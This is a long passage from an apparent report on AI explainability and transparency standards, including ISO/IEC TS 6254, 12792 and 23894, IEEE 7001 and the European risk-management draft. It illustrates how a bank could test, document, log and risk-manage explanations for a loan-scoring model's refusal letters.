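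Satisfaction surveys are easier to run than task-based tests, and researchers have developed several rating scales for explanations. Surveys can show that a letter is rude or confusing. But an applicant may be happy with a letter and still choose a change that wouldn't affect the decision, so a survey is a poor substitute for a task-based test. The loan officer's task should include cases where the model is wrong, since a good explanation ought to help the officer notice the error.

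### When the tests disagree

Two well-made tools can give different reasons for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. How much the tools disagree depends on the measure the bank uses. Suppose one tool's top three reasons are debts, missed payment and income, and another's are income, debts and time at address. They share two of three reasons, so their agreement is 67% by one measure. A stricter measure counts only shared reasons in the same position, and by that measure their agreement is 0%.

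Disagreement doesn't prove that either tool is wrong. Phillips and colleagues point out that one decision often has several very different counterfactuals. Paying off a loan might have led to approval, and so might a higher salary. But a bank could pick whichever tool gives the least embarrassing reasons, so an auditor should ask which tools the bank tried and why it chose the one it uses.

Tests can narrow the choice of tool, but different tools may do best on different tests. One tool might score highest on the deletion test and another on the stability test, while applicants might do best with a short letter that leaves out most of what either tool found. An auditor would put faithfulness first, but an applicant who only wants to reapply might prefer the short letter, provided that it is true.

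Researchers have not agreed on a measure either. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that researchers were discussing criteria for one family of explanations as early as 1995, but there is still no agreement on what counts as an explanation of a black box. The 2026 review of self-explaining systems identified no unified standard for evaluating explanations, and found that researchers chose metrics that seemed sensible for their own use case.

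### Can an auditor work without a threshold?

The complaint against standards without pass marks is that two auditors can examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions. One might pass the bank's letters after running a deletion test, while the other fails them after asking 20 customers what the letters mean. Nothing in the freely available text of TS 6254 would settle which auditor was right.

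Agarwal and Nene (2025) make a general version of this complaint in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*. They divide AI governance into laws, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. They argue that laws often require an assessment without specifying methods or benchmarks, which makes evaluations inconsistent. Their case studies concern fairness and incident reporting, but the argument fits explanations well. They list assessment procedures for matters such as classification performance, robustness and fairness, but none specifically for explanations.

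*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) finds that IEEE 7001, the transparency standard with graded levels, gives too little guidance for evaluating explainability. The paper offers a scoresheet based on what different stakeholders need, with an extra checklist for global explanations. Other researchers have proposed increasing levels of explainability, each with its own metric, according to *In Terms of Explainability* (2026). Levels are convenient for auditors, but a system that ranks high for developers may be useless to applicants.

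No single threshold could suit every audience and use. Phillips and colleagues accept that metrics for explanation accuracy "may not be universal or absolute". A 90% threshold for behavioural accuracy would be needlessly strict for a system that predicts how much paper a branch will use, but too lenient for the bank's rules, which would pass with 94% overall despite reaching only 60% for people with irregular incomes.

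It is also unclear how well people would do. Phillips and colleagues reviewed research on how people explain their own judgments and found these explanations largely unreliable. They also cite work showing that most types of explanation forensic scientists give juries are misleading or easy to misunderstand. Some people think machines should meet a much higher standard than humans, while others would accept the same one. Before setting a pass mark, the bank could run the same user test on old refusal letters written by its human underwriters. If the machine's letters did only slightly better, that would be an improvement, but perhaps not an impressive one.

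The reply is a convincing argument against a universal number, but a standard could still fix the test procedure and require each organisation to declare its audience, reference values and target before testing. ETSI already requires something similar for decisions, where the documentation has to name the measure of accuracy and the level the system should meet. For explanations, the bank might declare a target that an auditor could check: in a test with 300 people, at least 80% of refused applicants will be able to pick a change that would have got them the loan.

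The bank might set itself an easy target, such as 30%. If it had to publish the target, customers and regulators could at least see how low it was, and a regulator could set a minimum for lending. Suppliers might also tune their tools to the test, so the auditor should choose some of the cases and keep them secret until the test is run.

### What a certificate could cover

Agarwal and Nene put certification last in their framework, after standards, procedures and metrics. They point to an Indian standard from 2023, TEC 57050, which covers assessing, rating and certifying AI systems for fairness. A similar scheme for explanations would first need an agreed test procedure.

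Until then, a certifier can mostly check paperwork. Using ETSI's requirements, it could confirm that the bank lists its data sources, identifies who is liable for errors and specifies which events it logs. It could also confirm that the bank has filled in a scoresheet. These checks are useful because an investigator will need the records when something goes wrong. But the bank could pass all of them and still give applicants false reasons for its decisions.

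A buyer who wants to know whether the explanations are true should ask to see the test report behind the certificate. The report should give the model version, the test cases and reference values, and the results both on average and for each important group of applicants. The report applies only to the version tested, so the buyer needs a new one whenever the supplier retrains the model.

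## Where do explainability and transparency standards ask for the same information?

Explainability and transparency standards both cover basic facts about a system, such as its purpose, inputs, type of model and known weaknesses. Transparency standards also cover information that does not explain the system's decisions, such as energy use and working conditions. Most transparency standards leave out the reason for a particular output, which is what an applicant who is refused a loan wants to know.

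### The four levels of ISO/IEC 12792

The free preview of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) lists about fifty headings for information elements, arranged in four levels. The definitions are in the paid standard, so the bank's entries below rely on the headings' ordinary meaning.

The **context level** describes the system's surroundings. Its societal part has headings for labour practices and consumer needs. Under labour practices, the bank might state who typed up the old paper loan files that became its training data, and what it paid them. The environmental part covers the effects of running the system. For example, the ISO/IEC (2024) draft defines power usage effectiveness as a data centre's total energy consumption divided by that of its computing equipment. If the centre uses 1.3 gigawatt-hours a year and the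 equipment uses 1.0, the figure is 1.3. The other 0.3 gigawatt-hours went on cooling and other overheads.

The **system level** describes what the product does and how the organisation manages it. The bank might write that the system scores personal loans of up to €30,000 (intended purposes), that it is less accurate for irregular incomes (functional limitations) and that staff must not use it for companies (precluded uses). Other headings cover governance, expected inputs and outputs, logging, and access to internal elements. Another covers comparison with alternative systems, where the bank could report how its neural network performed against a scorecard. Rudin's rule for high-stakes decisions depends on that comparison.

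The **model level** covers the type of technology, the features the model extracts from its input, the algorithm, how the model is built and the computing resources required. If a language model reads the payslips and passes the income figure to a scorecard, the bank would mention it under the heading "dependence on other models", because an error in the first model becomes an error in the second.

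The **dataset level** covers where the data came from, how they were prepared, who maintains them, and their properties, biases and limitations. The 2024 draft treats datasets as stand-alone items because several systems can reuse the same one. If the bank trains a credit model and a fraud model on the same loan records, one description of those records can serve both.

None of the fifty headings mentions explanations. A bank could list an explainability component under system decomposition or capabilities, but it could also fill in the whole taxonomy without noticing that it lacked one.

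### Who decides what to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792 names and defines each item but does not specify which items an organisation must disclose. Its stated purpose is to help stakeholders identify and address their transparency needs. According to the 2024 draft, all four levels "can be considered" for a given system, and in ISO/IEC documents "can" expresses only a possibility. One bank could therefore fill in five headings and another all fifty, and both could truthfully say they had used the taxonomy.

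The names are still useful in a contract. If the bank asks a vendor for "the limitations", it may receive a page of legal disclaimers, but if it asks for functional limitations as ISO/IEC 12792 defines them, both sides can refer to the same text when they disagree. ISO/IEC also presents the taxonomy as a basis for standards on particular technologies, industries or regions, so a future standard for lending could make some items compulsory.

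ETSI's document on explicability requires a few information elements, including the system's purpose and its data sources. Although the title refers to explicability, a bank could supply all of these elements without giving any applicant a reason for its decision.

Clause 5.3 of ISO/IEC 12792 covers constraints on disclosure. It is missing from the contents list of the 2024 draft but appears in the final draft that ISO/IEC (2025) prepared in May 2025. The preview gives only the clause's title, but the constraints are probably security, privacy and confidentiality, which ISO/IEC 22989 already names. All three affect the bank. A vendor may regard the model's design as a trade secret, and the training records belong to real borrowers. An applicant who knows the exact cut-off for debts might also move a loan into a relative's name before applying.

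The 2024 draft defines a digital fingerprint, which could help with confidential items. The fingerprint is a short sequence of bits, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. The bank could publish its model's fingerprint without publishing the model. An auditor who later gained access to the model under a confidentiality agreement could then check that its fingerprint matched the published one.

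Appropriate disclosure also depends on the reader. The standard has about two pages on selected stakeholder roles and an annex of examples, and its introduction gives two cases. A customer, such as the bank before it buys a scoring model, needs information to decide whether a system suits its situation, and an auditor needs it to assess whether the system meets the requirements that apply to it. Both are professional readers who want to judge a whole system, whereas the ten roles in TS 6254 include an AI subject who may care about only one decision.

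### Matching the two documents

The table below lists headings from ISO/IEC 12792 and how an explanation, as defined in TS 6254, would use each item. The matching is an interpretation because the text of the clauses is behind a paywall.

| Information | Heading in ISO/IEC 12792 | Use in an explanation | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Intended purposes (system) | Lets an auditor judge whether the model's reasons suit its task | Both |
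| Input features | Features extracted from input data (model) | Provides the items to which a feature-based explanation assigns contributions | Both |
| Model type | Type of technology used (model) | Narrows the choice of explanation methods | Both |
| Limitations | Functional limitations (system) | Warns the loan officer when to doubt a score | Both |
| Access to internal elements | Access to internal elements (system) | Determines whether engineers can use methods that need internal values | Both |
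| Labour practices | Labour practices (context) | None | Transparency only |
| Energy use | Environmental context (context), computational costs (model) | None | Transparency only |
| Origin of training data | Data provenance (dataset) | Little, for a single decision | Mainly transparency |
| Reason for one output | None | The main content of a local explanation | Explainability only |
| Change that would reverse one output | None | The main content of a counterfactual explanation | Explainability only |
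| Reference group for Shapley values | None | Fixes what the explanation compares the applicant with | Neither, by heading |

ISO/IEC 12792 and the TS 6254 draft both cover limitations, but the heading in ISO/IEC 12792 concerns limitations of the system, such as scoring irregular incomes badly, while the annex in the TS 6254 draft concerns limitations of explanations, such as overloading people with information. A bank should document both, since a good model can come with a poor explanation tool.

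Data provenance is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. The origin of the training data does little to explain why the bank refused one person, but the applicant with the wrongly recorded missed payment needs to know where that particular record came from. In ISO/IEC 12792, this information would probably fall under production data, meaning the data that a system handles in use, but a general entry there would state only that payment histories come from a credit bureau.

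How much the two documents overlap depends on the model. If the bank discloses a full scorecard under "algorithm used for processing", that entry is also a global explanation, and applicants can use it to work out their own deductions. If the bank uses a neural network, the entry might give the number of layers and the training method, which would help an engineer choose an explanation tool but would mean nothing to the applicant.

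Documentation and explanations are also needed at different rates. A bank that retrains its model four times a year and refuses 20,000 people in that time needs four sets of documentation and 20,000 explanations. People can write the documentation by hand, but software has to produce most of the explanations, and the two can become inconsistent. For example, the documentation might describe a feature as debts divided by income before tax, while the template for refusal letters calls it debts divided by take-home pay. An applicant who checked the figure would conclude that the bank had made a mistake. It is safer to write each description once and have the letter template copy it from the documentation.

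### Documented but unexplained, and the reverse

Suppose the applicant tries two lenders. The first uses a neural network, has filled in every heading in ISO/IEC 12792 and even publishes the network's parameters. Its letter gives the model's predicted risk of default, 0.60, and the lender's limit, 0.50. The applicant can look up where the training data came from, how much electricity the training used and how often the model is wrong, but the documentation doesn't show whether the debts or the missed payment pushed the prediction over the limit.

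The second lender uses the scorecard and publishes nothing about it. Its letter lists the deductions of 40 and 60 points, the total of 500 and the pass mark of 520. The applicant knows why the lender said no and what would have changed the answer. However, an auditor cannot tell from the letter which borrowers the scorecard is based on, or whether people with high debts default more often.

The first lender's problem is easier to fix, because its engineers, or anyone else who downloads the parameters, could try to explain the network with a post hoc method. An auditor or anyone else with enough of the second lender's refusal letters could reconstruct the scorecard, but could not learn from the letters what data and decisions went into it.

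*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), an account of the draft that became IEEE 7001-2021, reports that the drafters discussed whether a system is transparent in the first lender's situation, where people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand how the parts behave together. They also debated whether a plain log is enough or whether the information has to come with an interpretation. An interpretation is easier to use, but the system generates it, so it can add errors or bias.

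The IEEE draft defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. The first lender's documentation would not meet that definition for the applicant, although it might for an engineer. The draft defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making, which makes it part of transparency. In the ISO/IEC documents, the two properties overlap, but each covers things that the other does not.

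The honesty condition matters too, because it would rule out the letter that gave high debts as the reason for a refusal based on postcode. That letter counts as an explanation under the TS 6254 draft.

### How IEEE 7001 grades transparency

IEEE (2022) published the standard in March 2022 and offers it for free, whereas ISO/IEC charges 181 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 12792. The IEEE standard applies to software as well as robots, and its draft included loan recommendation systems as an example. It has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable), for each of five stakeholder groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and other expert witnesses.

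An assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has the property that a level requires. Winfield and colleagues published shortened versions of the draft levels for two of the groups, written for robots. The table gives the shortened levels for accident investigators, with a rough equivalent for the bank.

| Level | Draft requirement for a robot | Rough equivalent for a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
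| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A device records the situation around the robot before and during an accident | The bank keeps the application and what the loan officer saw on screen |
| 2 | A log records sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions, with dates and times | A log records the applicant's data, the officer's actions and the score, with dates and times |
| 3 | The log follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The log follows a standard format and includes the refusal |
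| 4 | The log includes the reasons for those decisions | The log includes the two deductions |
| 5 | The designers supply tools for visualising the log | Investigators get a viewer for stepping through the case |

Each level includes the ones below it. The first three levels record what happened, and level 4 adds why. Level 4 is easy to meet with a scorecard. Winfield and colleagues note that meeting it for robots would require access to internal processes that the software interface does not normally provide. A bank that rents a model from a vendor has much the same problem. With a neural network, the bank could log only what its explanation tool reported. An assessor who checked only that the log contained reasons would pass it even if the reasons were wrong, so enforcing the honesty condition also requires someone to test the tool for faithfulness.

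The levels for end users work differently, because a designer can meet a higher one without meeting the lower ones. Level 1 is a user manual, and level 2 is an interactive version of it. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 answers "what would you do if...?" For the applicant, levels 3 and 4 would provide a local explanation and a counterfactual one. The draft left level 5 undefined for this group, but the published standard has five levels for every group, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

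In the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a bank could comply with a user manual alone. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that simply claiming compliance would be misleading, and say that the correct description gives the level for each group. Their example is a fictional talking teddy bear, which reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for each of the three expert groups.

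The organisation chooses which levels to aim for, ideally after an ethical risk assessment. In another invented case, the maker of a hospital vacuum cleaner stops at level 3 for accident investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so a record of why it acted as it did is not essential. It is useful to write down why a higher level is unnecessary so that other people can challenge the reasoning. A bank would find it much harder to defend stopping at level 3 for a credit model, because both the applicant and the investigator want to know the reasons for a decision.

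### What the bank has to keep

Explaining an old decision requires records made at the time. Suppose the bank refuses the scorecard applicant in March, raises the deduction for a missed payment from 40 points to 90 in June, and the applicant asks about the refusal in September. Lower debts would have raised the applicant's score to 560 on the March scorecard, above the 520 needed, but only from 450 to 510 on the new one. If the bank uses the new scorecard to explain the refusal, it will wrongly tell the applicant that paying off debts would not have been enough.

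To explain why it refused the loan, the bank needs both the March scorecard and the applicant's March data. If the applicant's debts have since fallen below 40% of income, the March scorecard gives 560 points with September's data. That is a pass, so the bank couldn't use it to explain the refusal.

ISO/IEC 24970 is the planned international standard on AI system logging. ISO and IEC members voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in the newsletter article *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final draft stage. DIN's project page (2026) already gives it a 2026 number but still lists the German version as a final draft. The details here come from the draft that members voted on, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), and may have changed since.

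According to the draft, a log can include inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and snapshots of the system's condition, including the state of the model. A typical entry has a time, a source, a code for the type of event and the data themselves. For the March refusal, the bank could record:

- **Time:** 4 March, 10:15:07, with the time zone
- **Source:** the scoring service, with the fingerprint of the scorecard file
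- **Event:** a scoring decision
- **Data:** debts at 45% of income, one missed payment, a score of 500, refusal
- **Link:** the number of the credit bureau record that reported the missed payment

The link lets staff trace the error if the missed payment turns out to be wrong. The draft requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable, but only where this is technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk. It also recommends that logging have clear objectives, such as user redress.

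These conditions let the bank decide much of what it logs. ISO/IEC makes risk the main consideration in choosing what to log, so a bank that saw little risk in a wrong explanation could decide to keep only the score. However, its technical documentation would have to explain and justify its criteria for logging events. The bank could use the same text under "logging and storing" in ISO/IEC 12792. The draft's clause on required information may oblige the bank to record the model version, but only the clause's heading is available for free.

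Even a log with the right inputs doesn't contain the reason for a decision. IEEE SA gives the example of driverless cars whose simple event recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why. CEN's European logging draft has a similar limit, because it defines traceability for the AI Act by whether logs let someone verify that a system was working as intended. For a scorecard, a bank can work out the reasons afterwards from the inputs and the version. For a neural network, the bank should store the explanation as well as the inputs. The stored explanation shows what the bank told the applicant, and the inputs and the old model let the bank answer new questions later, such as whether a smaller loan would have been approved.

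This kind of data takes up little storage. If a loan application has 300 features at 8 bytes each, a million applications take up 2.4 gigabytes. A network with 5 million parameters at 4 bytes each takes up 20 megabytes, so a year of monthly versions takes up 240 megabytes. ISO/IEC warns that logging can slow a system down and add to its costs, which is a bigger concern for a camera that records all day than for a loan model.

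Privacy is the harder limit for the bank. The draft allows for logs with personal identities removed, including by altering data that could identify someone indirectly. The bank could use such a log to track how often it refuses people because of debts, but not to find the March applicant's record. It could keep a full log for as long as applicants can complain, then a de-identified one.

Applicants may also have trouble seeing the log. The draft has headings on access for third parties, AI users and AI providers, but none for the people a decision affects. Unless an applicant counts as a third party, or the law gives them a right to the data, they have to rely on the bank to look up the entry and report it accurately.

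## How does explainability fit into risk management?

A lack of explainability is a source of risk, because faults can go unnoticed when nobody can explain a system's outputs. An explanation that helps someone catch a fault is a risk control. But an explanation can also do harm, for example by making a wrong score look convincing to a loan officer. The European draft on AI risk management appears to rank information for users last among the controls, and experiments on people who receive AI advice with explanations mostly support that ranking.

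### A missing explanation as a risk source

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), applies ISO 31000, a general guideline on managing risk in any organisation, to AI. Its free preview follows the clauses of ISO 31000 one by one and in several places adds only that the ISO 31000 guidance applies, so a bank needs both documents. The bank first defines the scope and its criteria for judging risk. It then identifies, analyses and evaluates the risks, decides how to treat them, and monitors and records the results.

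Most of the preview's material on explainability comes under the principle that risk management should be inclusive. According to ISO/IEC, the complexity of AI makes systems harder to explain, and stakeholders can help to set goals for explainability and describe how to reach them. An organisation can also tailor its reports to different readers. The examples given are regulators, business owners and model risk evaluators, but not loan applicants. A table on the organisation's surroundings also lists a lack of transparency as something that can affect stakeholders' perceptions, which, read on its own, makes an opaque lending model a problem for the bank's reputation.

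The risk source is covered in Annex B, whose text is in the paid part of the standard. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* lists seven headings for risk sources, including "lack of transparency and explainability", level of automation and hardware issues. It also lists eleven objectives, the subject of Annex A, including "transparency and explainability". Transparency and explainability are therefore an objective, and their absence is a possible source of risk.

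What a bank writes in its risk register depends on whether it treats explainability as an objective or the lack of it as a risk source. If explainability is an objective, refusing an applicant without giving a reason is a failure even when the refusal is correct. If the lack of it is only a risk source, it matters for its consequences, such as a wrongly recorded missed payment that nobody finds. A bank that enters both without linking them may count one problem twice. If it enters only the risk source, it could close the entry once it had another way to find wrong records, and still give applicants no reasons.

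### The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and the assessment in ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so unlike ISO/IEC 23894, it sets requirements that an auditor can certify an organization against. Annex C lists much the same objectives and risk sources as ISO/IEC 23894, and Annex A lists controls. Eticas' *Transparency & Explainability*, which maps AI risks to legal and technical documents, links the risk that people cannot understand a system to the controls under A.8, which cover information for interested parties.

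Under these four controls, the organisation gives users the information they need, provides a way for people to report adverse impacts, plans how to tell users about incidents, and documents its obligations to report to interested parties. The reporting channel could help the applicant whose payment record is wrong, but only if the applicant already suspects the error. None of the four controls requires the bank to give a reason for an individual decision.

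The bank can also leave out controls that it considers unnecessary, as long as it justifies this in a document called a statement of applicability. Anyone relying on a certificate should therefore ask to see the statement. If the bank has kept A.8, they should also ask what information it decided users need.

A.5 requires the organisation to assess the system's impact on individuals, groups and society. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that A.5 does not list categories of risk, so evaluators need another source for them. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, provides guidance on when to carry out the assessment, who should approve it, and how to document the system's reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms, including those from failures and misuse.

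The impact assessment is the best place for the bank to start, because it begins with the people affected. An assessor who asks what happens to someone after a mistaken refusal will soon ask how that person would discover the mistake. The bank could then copy the answer into its risk register. But ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so an assessor could leave the question out without breaching it.

### Whose risk is the bank managing?

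ISO 31000, as quoted in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, defines risk management as activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk. Risk here means a deviation from the organisation's objectives, whether good or bad, so approving more loans than planned could count as a risk with a positive outcome.

The European draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), uses "risk" in a different sense. It covers only potential harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO/IEC 23894 warns in a note that these two meanings of "risk" often cause confusion.

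Suppose a fuller refusal letter would cost the bank €80,000 a year in extra complaints, while the short letter costs it €50,000 a year in compensation and lost customers. The short letter is €30,000 a year better for the bank's finances. Under the European draft, however, neither figure counts as a risk, and the bank would have to assess how often the short letter leaves someone's rights unprotected and how serious that is.

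AESIA's *Risk management guideline* (2025), from the Spanish agency that supervises AI, lists four responses to risk: mitigate it, accept it, avoid it or transfer it, for example by buying insurance. The agency adds that transfer is by its nature a way of managing the organisation's own risk. A policy that pays the bank's legal costs reduces the bank's financial risk, but the applicant is just as likely to be wrongly refused.

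ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to consider a system's impact on stakeholders and how AI interacts with existing social patterns in ways that affect fairness, privacy and human rights. A bank that makes fair treatment one of its objectives can therefore manage the risk to applicants under this standard. However, the bank chooses its own objectives, whereas the European draft specifies which kinds of harm count.

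Older descriptions of the European project are less clear about whether it excludes organisations' own risks. The abstract for DIN's *AI Risk Management*, a page on the German version, mentions impacts on "individuals, organisations, market and society". The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* in February 2026 that a revised scope was awaiting approval, and the May draft excludes organisations' own risks. A bank whose plans rely on the earlier wording should check them against the new scope.

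In the meantime, people combine the documents. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches tasks under the Act's risk management article to clauses of ISO/IEC 23894 and to ISO/IEC 42001. The steps correspond, since both approaches identify, analyse and respond to risks. However, if a bank copied its existing risk register into the European process, many of the entries could describe harm to the bank rather than to the people its AI systems affect.

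### Explanation as a control in the NIST framework

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary, has four functions: Govern (setting policies and responsibilities), Map (establishing the context), Measure (assessing the risks) and Manage (deciding what to do about them). Explainability has its own entry, Measure 2.9, which calls on organisations to explain, validate and document the model, and to interpret its output in the context established under Map, so that the results inform responsible use and governance.

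Under the Map function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, a bank could record that its loan officers use a model's score to decide on personal loans and can override that score. Under Measure 2.9, it could explain the model and find that the scores are unreliable for applicants with irregular incomes. Under Manage, it could then require an officer to assess those applications without the score.

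In this example, the explanation reduces risk only when the bank acts on it. If the bank files the finding and changes nothing, it has done what Measure 2.9 describes, but the applicants are no better off. Measure 2.9 refers to informing use and governance, which suggests that NIST sees explanation as evidence for a later decision.

NIST's companion playbook offers optional suggestions for Measure 2.9. It recommends using inherently interpretable models where possible, and testing explanations before deployment with the people who will use them and, potentially, the people the system affects.

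### From hazard to residual risk

The European draft has a stricter sequence, which its introduction bases on product safety. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a catalogue page that reproduces many of the draft's definitions, distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people are exposed to the hazard. Harm is injury or damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights.

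Suppose the lending model uses postcodes in a way that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage. The model's reliance on postcodes is the hazard, scoring an applicant from one of the affected areas is the hazardous situation, and discrimination is the harm. A missing explanation is a separate factor that makes the harm more likely to continue, because neither the officer nor the applicant can see that the postcode affected the score.

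The bank, as provider, would then work through the clauses roughly in this order:

1. **Risk analysis.** Describe the intended purpose and the misuse that the bank can reasonably foresee, such as officers approving whatever the screen recommends. Identify the hazards and estimate the risks.
2. **Risk evaluation.** Compare each risk with criteria that the bank has set in advance.
3. **Testing.** Write a test plan, run the tests and report the results.
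4. **Risk control.** Choose measures, put them in place and verify them.
5. **Residual risk.** Evaluate what remains of each risk, then the overall remaining risk.
6. **Review and follow-up.** Review the process, then collect information after launch and act on it.

The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no acceptable level. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or the European Commission's later guidelines.

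AESIA's simple scoring method multiplies a risk's probability, rated from 1 to 3, by its impact, rated from 1 to 5. In its example, a company sells a system that recommends employees for promotion, and the risk is a leak of personal data. The probability is 3 and the impact is 4, so the risk scores 12. The company accepts scores up to 4, so it adds access controls, which reduce the score to 4. If the impact is still 4, the probability must have fallen from 3 to 1.

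This limit is hard to meet by providing explanations. Suppose the same company worries about discriminatory promotions, again rates the risk at 3 × 4 = 12, and responds by showing managers the reasons for each recommendation. If managers catch enough bad recommendations to lower the probability from "very likely" to "probable", the risk falls to 2 × 4 = 8, still twice the limit. The explanations would have to make discrimination "unlikely", and the company would need evidence that they did.

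These numbers are only labels for ordered categories, and AESIA describes the exercise as qualitative and subjective. Multiplying them is particularly awkward when the risk is to rights. The draft notes that some fundamental rights are absolute and can never be limited, while others allow interference under certain conditions. A low probability doesn't make it acceptable to plan for breaching an absolute right. The draft has a separate annex on fundamental rights, with a heading on acceptability criteria for interfering with them.

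It also defines vulnerable groups. According to a note reproduced by iTeh Standards, these can include people in a weak position because they lack ways to seek redress, such as the right to an explanation or to contest a decision. Another note mentions financial distress. Some applicants could therefore count as vulnerable partly because nobody explains decisions to them, and the bank should look more closely at the risks they face.

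### Where information for users ranks

The draft has about three pages on a hierarchy of risk control, but the text is behind a paywall. *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German association of electrical engineers (VDE), describes three levels. Providers start with inherently safe design, then add protective measures, and use information and training for users only as a last resort. VDE published this in February, before the May draft, so details may have changed.

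Machine safety uses this same order. A manufacturer should redesign a saw so that nobody can touch the blade, fit a guard if that is impossible, and only then print a warning. The warning comes last because it works only if someone reads, understands, remembers and acts on it every time.

The AI Act's own article on risk management seems to give a partial order of priority, although VDE states that it gives none. The article first calls for removing or reducing risks through design as far as technically feasible, then for measures against risks "that cannot be eliminated", which implies that design comes first. The third item is information for deployers and, where appropriate, training. The Act doesn't describe this item as a last resort, so VDE is right that this part of the ranking comes from the standard.

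An explanation can belong at any of the three levels, depending on how the bank uses it. The free part of the draft does not classify explanations, so the placement below is an interpretation.

| What the bank does | Likely level | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a neural network with a readable scorecard | Safe design | The scorecard has to be accurate and fair |
| Finds in testing that the model relies on postcodes, then removes that reliance | Safe design | The explanation method has to find the problem, and the fix has to work |
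| Automatically holds any refusal that depends on a single disputed record | Protective measure | The software has to identify the deciding record correctly |
| Shows the loan officer the main reasons for a score | User information | The officer has to notice what is wrong and override the score |
| Teaches officers when the explanations are unreliable | Training | Officers have to remember this under time pressure |

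Therefore, if the bank can feasibly remove the postcode problem from the model, it can't leave it in and rely on officers to spot it in the explanations. The same explanation method is more useful to developers before launch, because a developer who finds the fault protects every later applicant, while an officer has to find it again in each case.

A refusal letter to the applicant is harder to classify. The draft defines a user as a person who interacts with the system, and an applicant who only receives a letter does not clearly interact with it. But according to a note to the definition of risk, the probability of harm includes "the possibility to avoid or limit the harm". A letter that lets the applicant correct a wrong record within a week limits the harm, so the bank could reasonably count it as reducing risk. The letter would not help applicants who don't open it or don't feel able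 to dispute the decision.

Information also serves to disclose the risks that remain at the end of the process. According to VDE, if the overall residual risk is acceptable, the provider documents the remaining risks and communicates them in the instructions for use. If it is unacceptable, the provider may not put the system on the market. Telling users that a model is less accurate for applicants with irregular incomes doesn't in itself reduce the risk, so a provider who counts this disclosure as a control overstates the risk reduction. An instruction to assess those applicants by hand may reduce the risk.

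Much of what the AI Act requires is paperwork of this sort. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer et al., 2026) splits the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 87 obligations. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified each obligation as addressing a risk source specific to AI, requiring a process, or requiring documents. Each vote counted for 0.33, 0.66 or 1.00, depending on the rater's confidence, so two medium-confidence votes for "document" would outweigh one high-confidence vote for "AI risk".

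Only a minority of the 87 obligations directly address an AI-specific risk source. Schnitzer and colleagues cite the duty to state the provider's name and contact details as an example of one unrelated to any such source. Lawyers might have classified some of the obligations differently. Requirements for processes and documents can still reduce risk indirectly, since a refused applicant needs somewhere to send a complaint.

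*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a more useful question in its checklist for providers: which of the information they give to deployers serves to eliminate or reduce risks? A bank could ask this about every line of its own instructions. Under the Act, providers must also consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, so a chart that only a statistician understands is a poor risk control in a branch office.

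### How explanations can do harm

VDE lists human oversight among the areas that require controls because it reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough thought. Slides published by artificialintelligenceact.eu (2024) list automation bias among the risks the AI Act covers. Explanations may not prevent it, even though they let an officer see and judge the reasons for an output.

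ISO/IEC TS 6254 is more cautious. Annex C of the March 2025 draft has about four pages on concerns and limitations. Only the annex's headings are free to read, so the account below relies on their ordinary meaning and on research into the same problems.

**Confirmation bias** means giving more weight to whatever supports an existing belief, so even an accurate explanation can strengthen a prejudice. For example, an officer who already distrusts self-employed applicants sees "irregular income" at the top of the list of reasons and stops reading before the third, which is a record that looks wrong.

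**Over-interpretation** means reading more into an explanation than it contains. An applicant who learns that debts added 0.20 to the predicted risk may conclude that paying them off would lower the risk by 0.20, but a Shapley value doesn't guarantee that. Experts make similar mistakes. In a survey of 197 data scientists for *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues found that respondents trusted explanation tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

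The annex has two related headings, misinterpretation and "abhor a vacuum". The second presumably refers to people filling gaps in an explanation with their own guesses. If a letter mentions debts without saying which ones, an applicant may assume it means the mortgage and pay off the wrong loan.

Excessive persuasion is the most serious problem for the loan officer. A plausible reason, like those the language model gave in the religion test, can make an officer more confident without making them better informed. Beginners may be especially easy to persuade because they have less knowledge to check a fluent explanation against.

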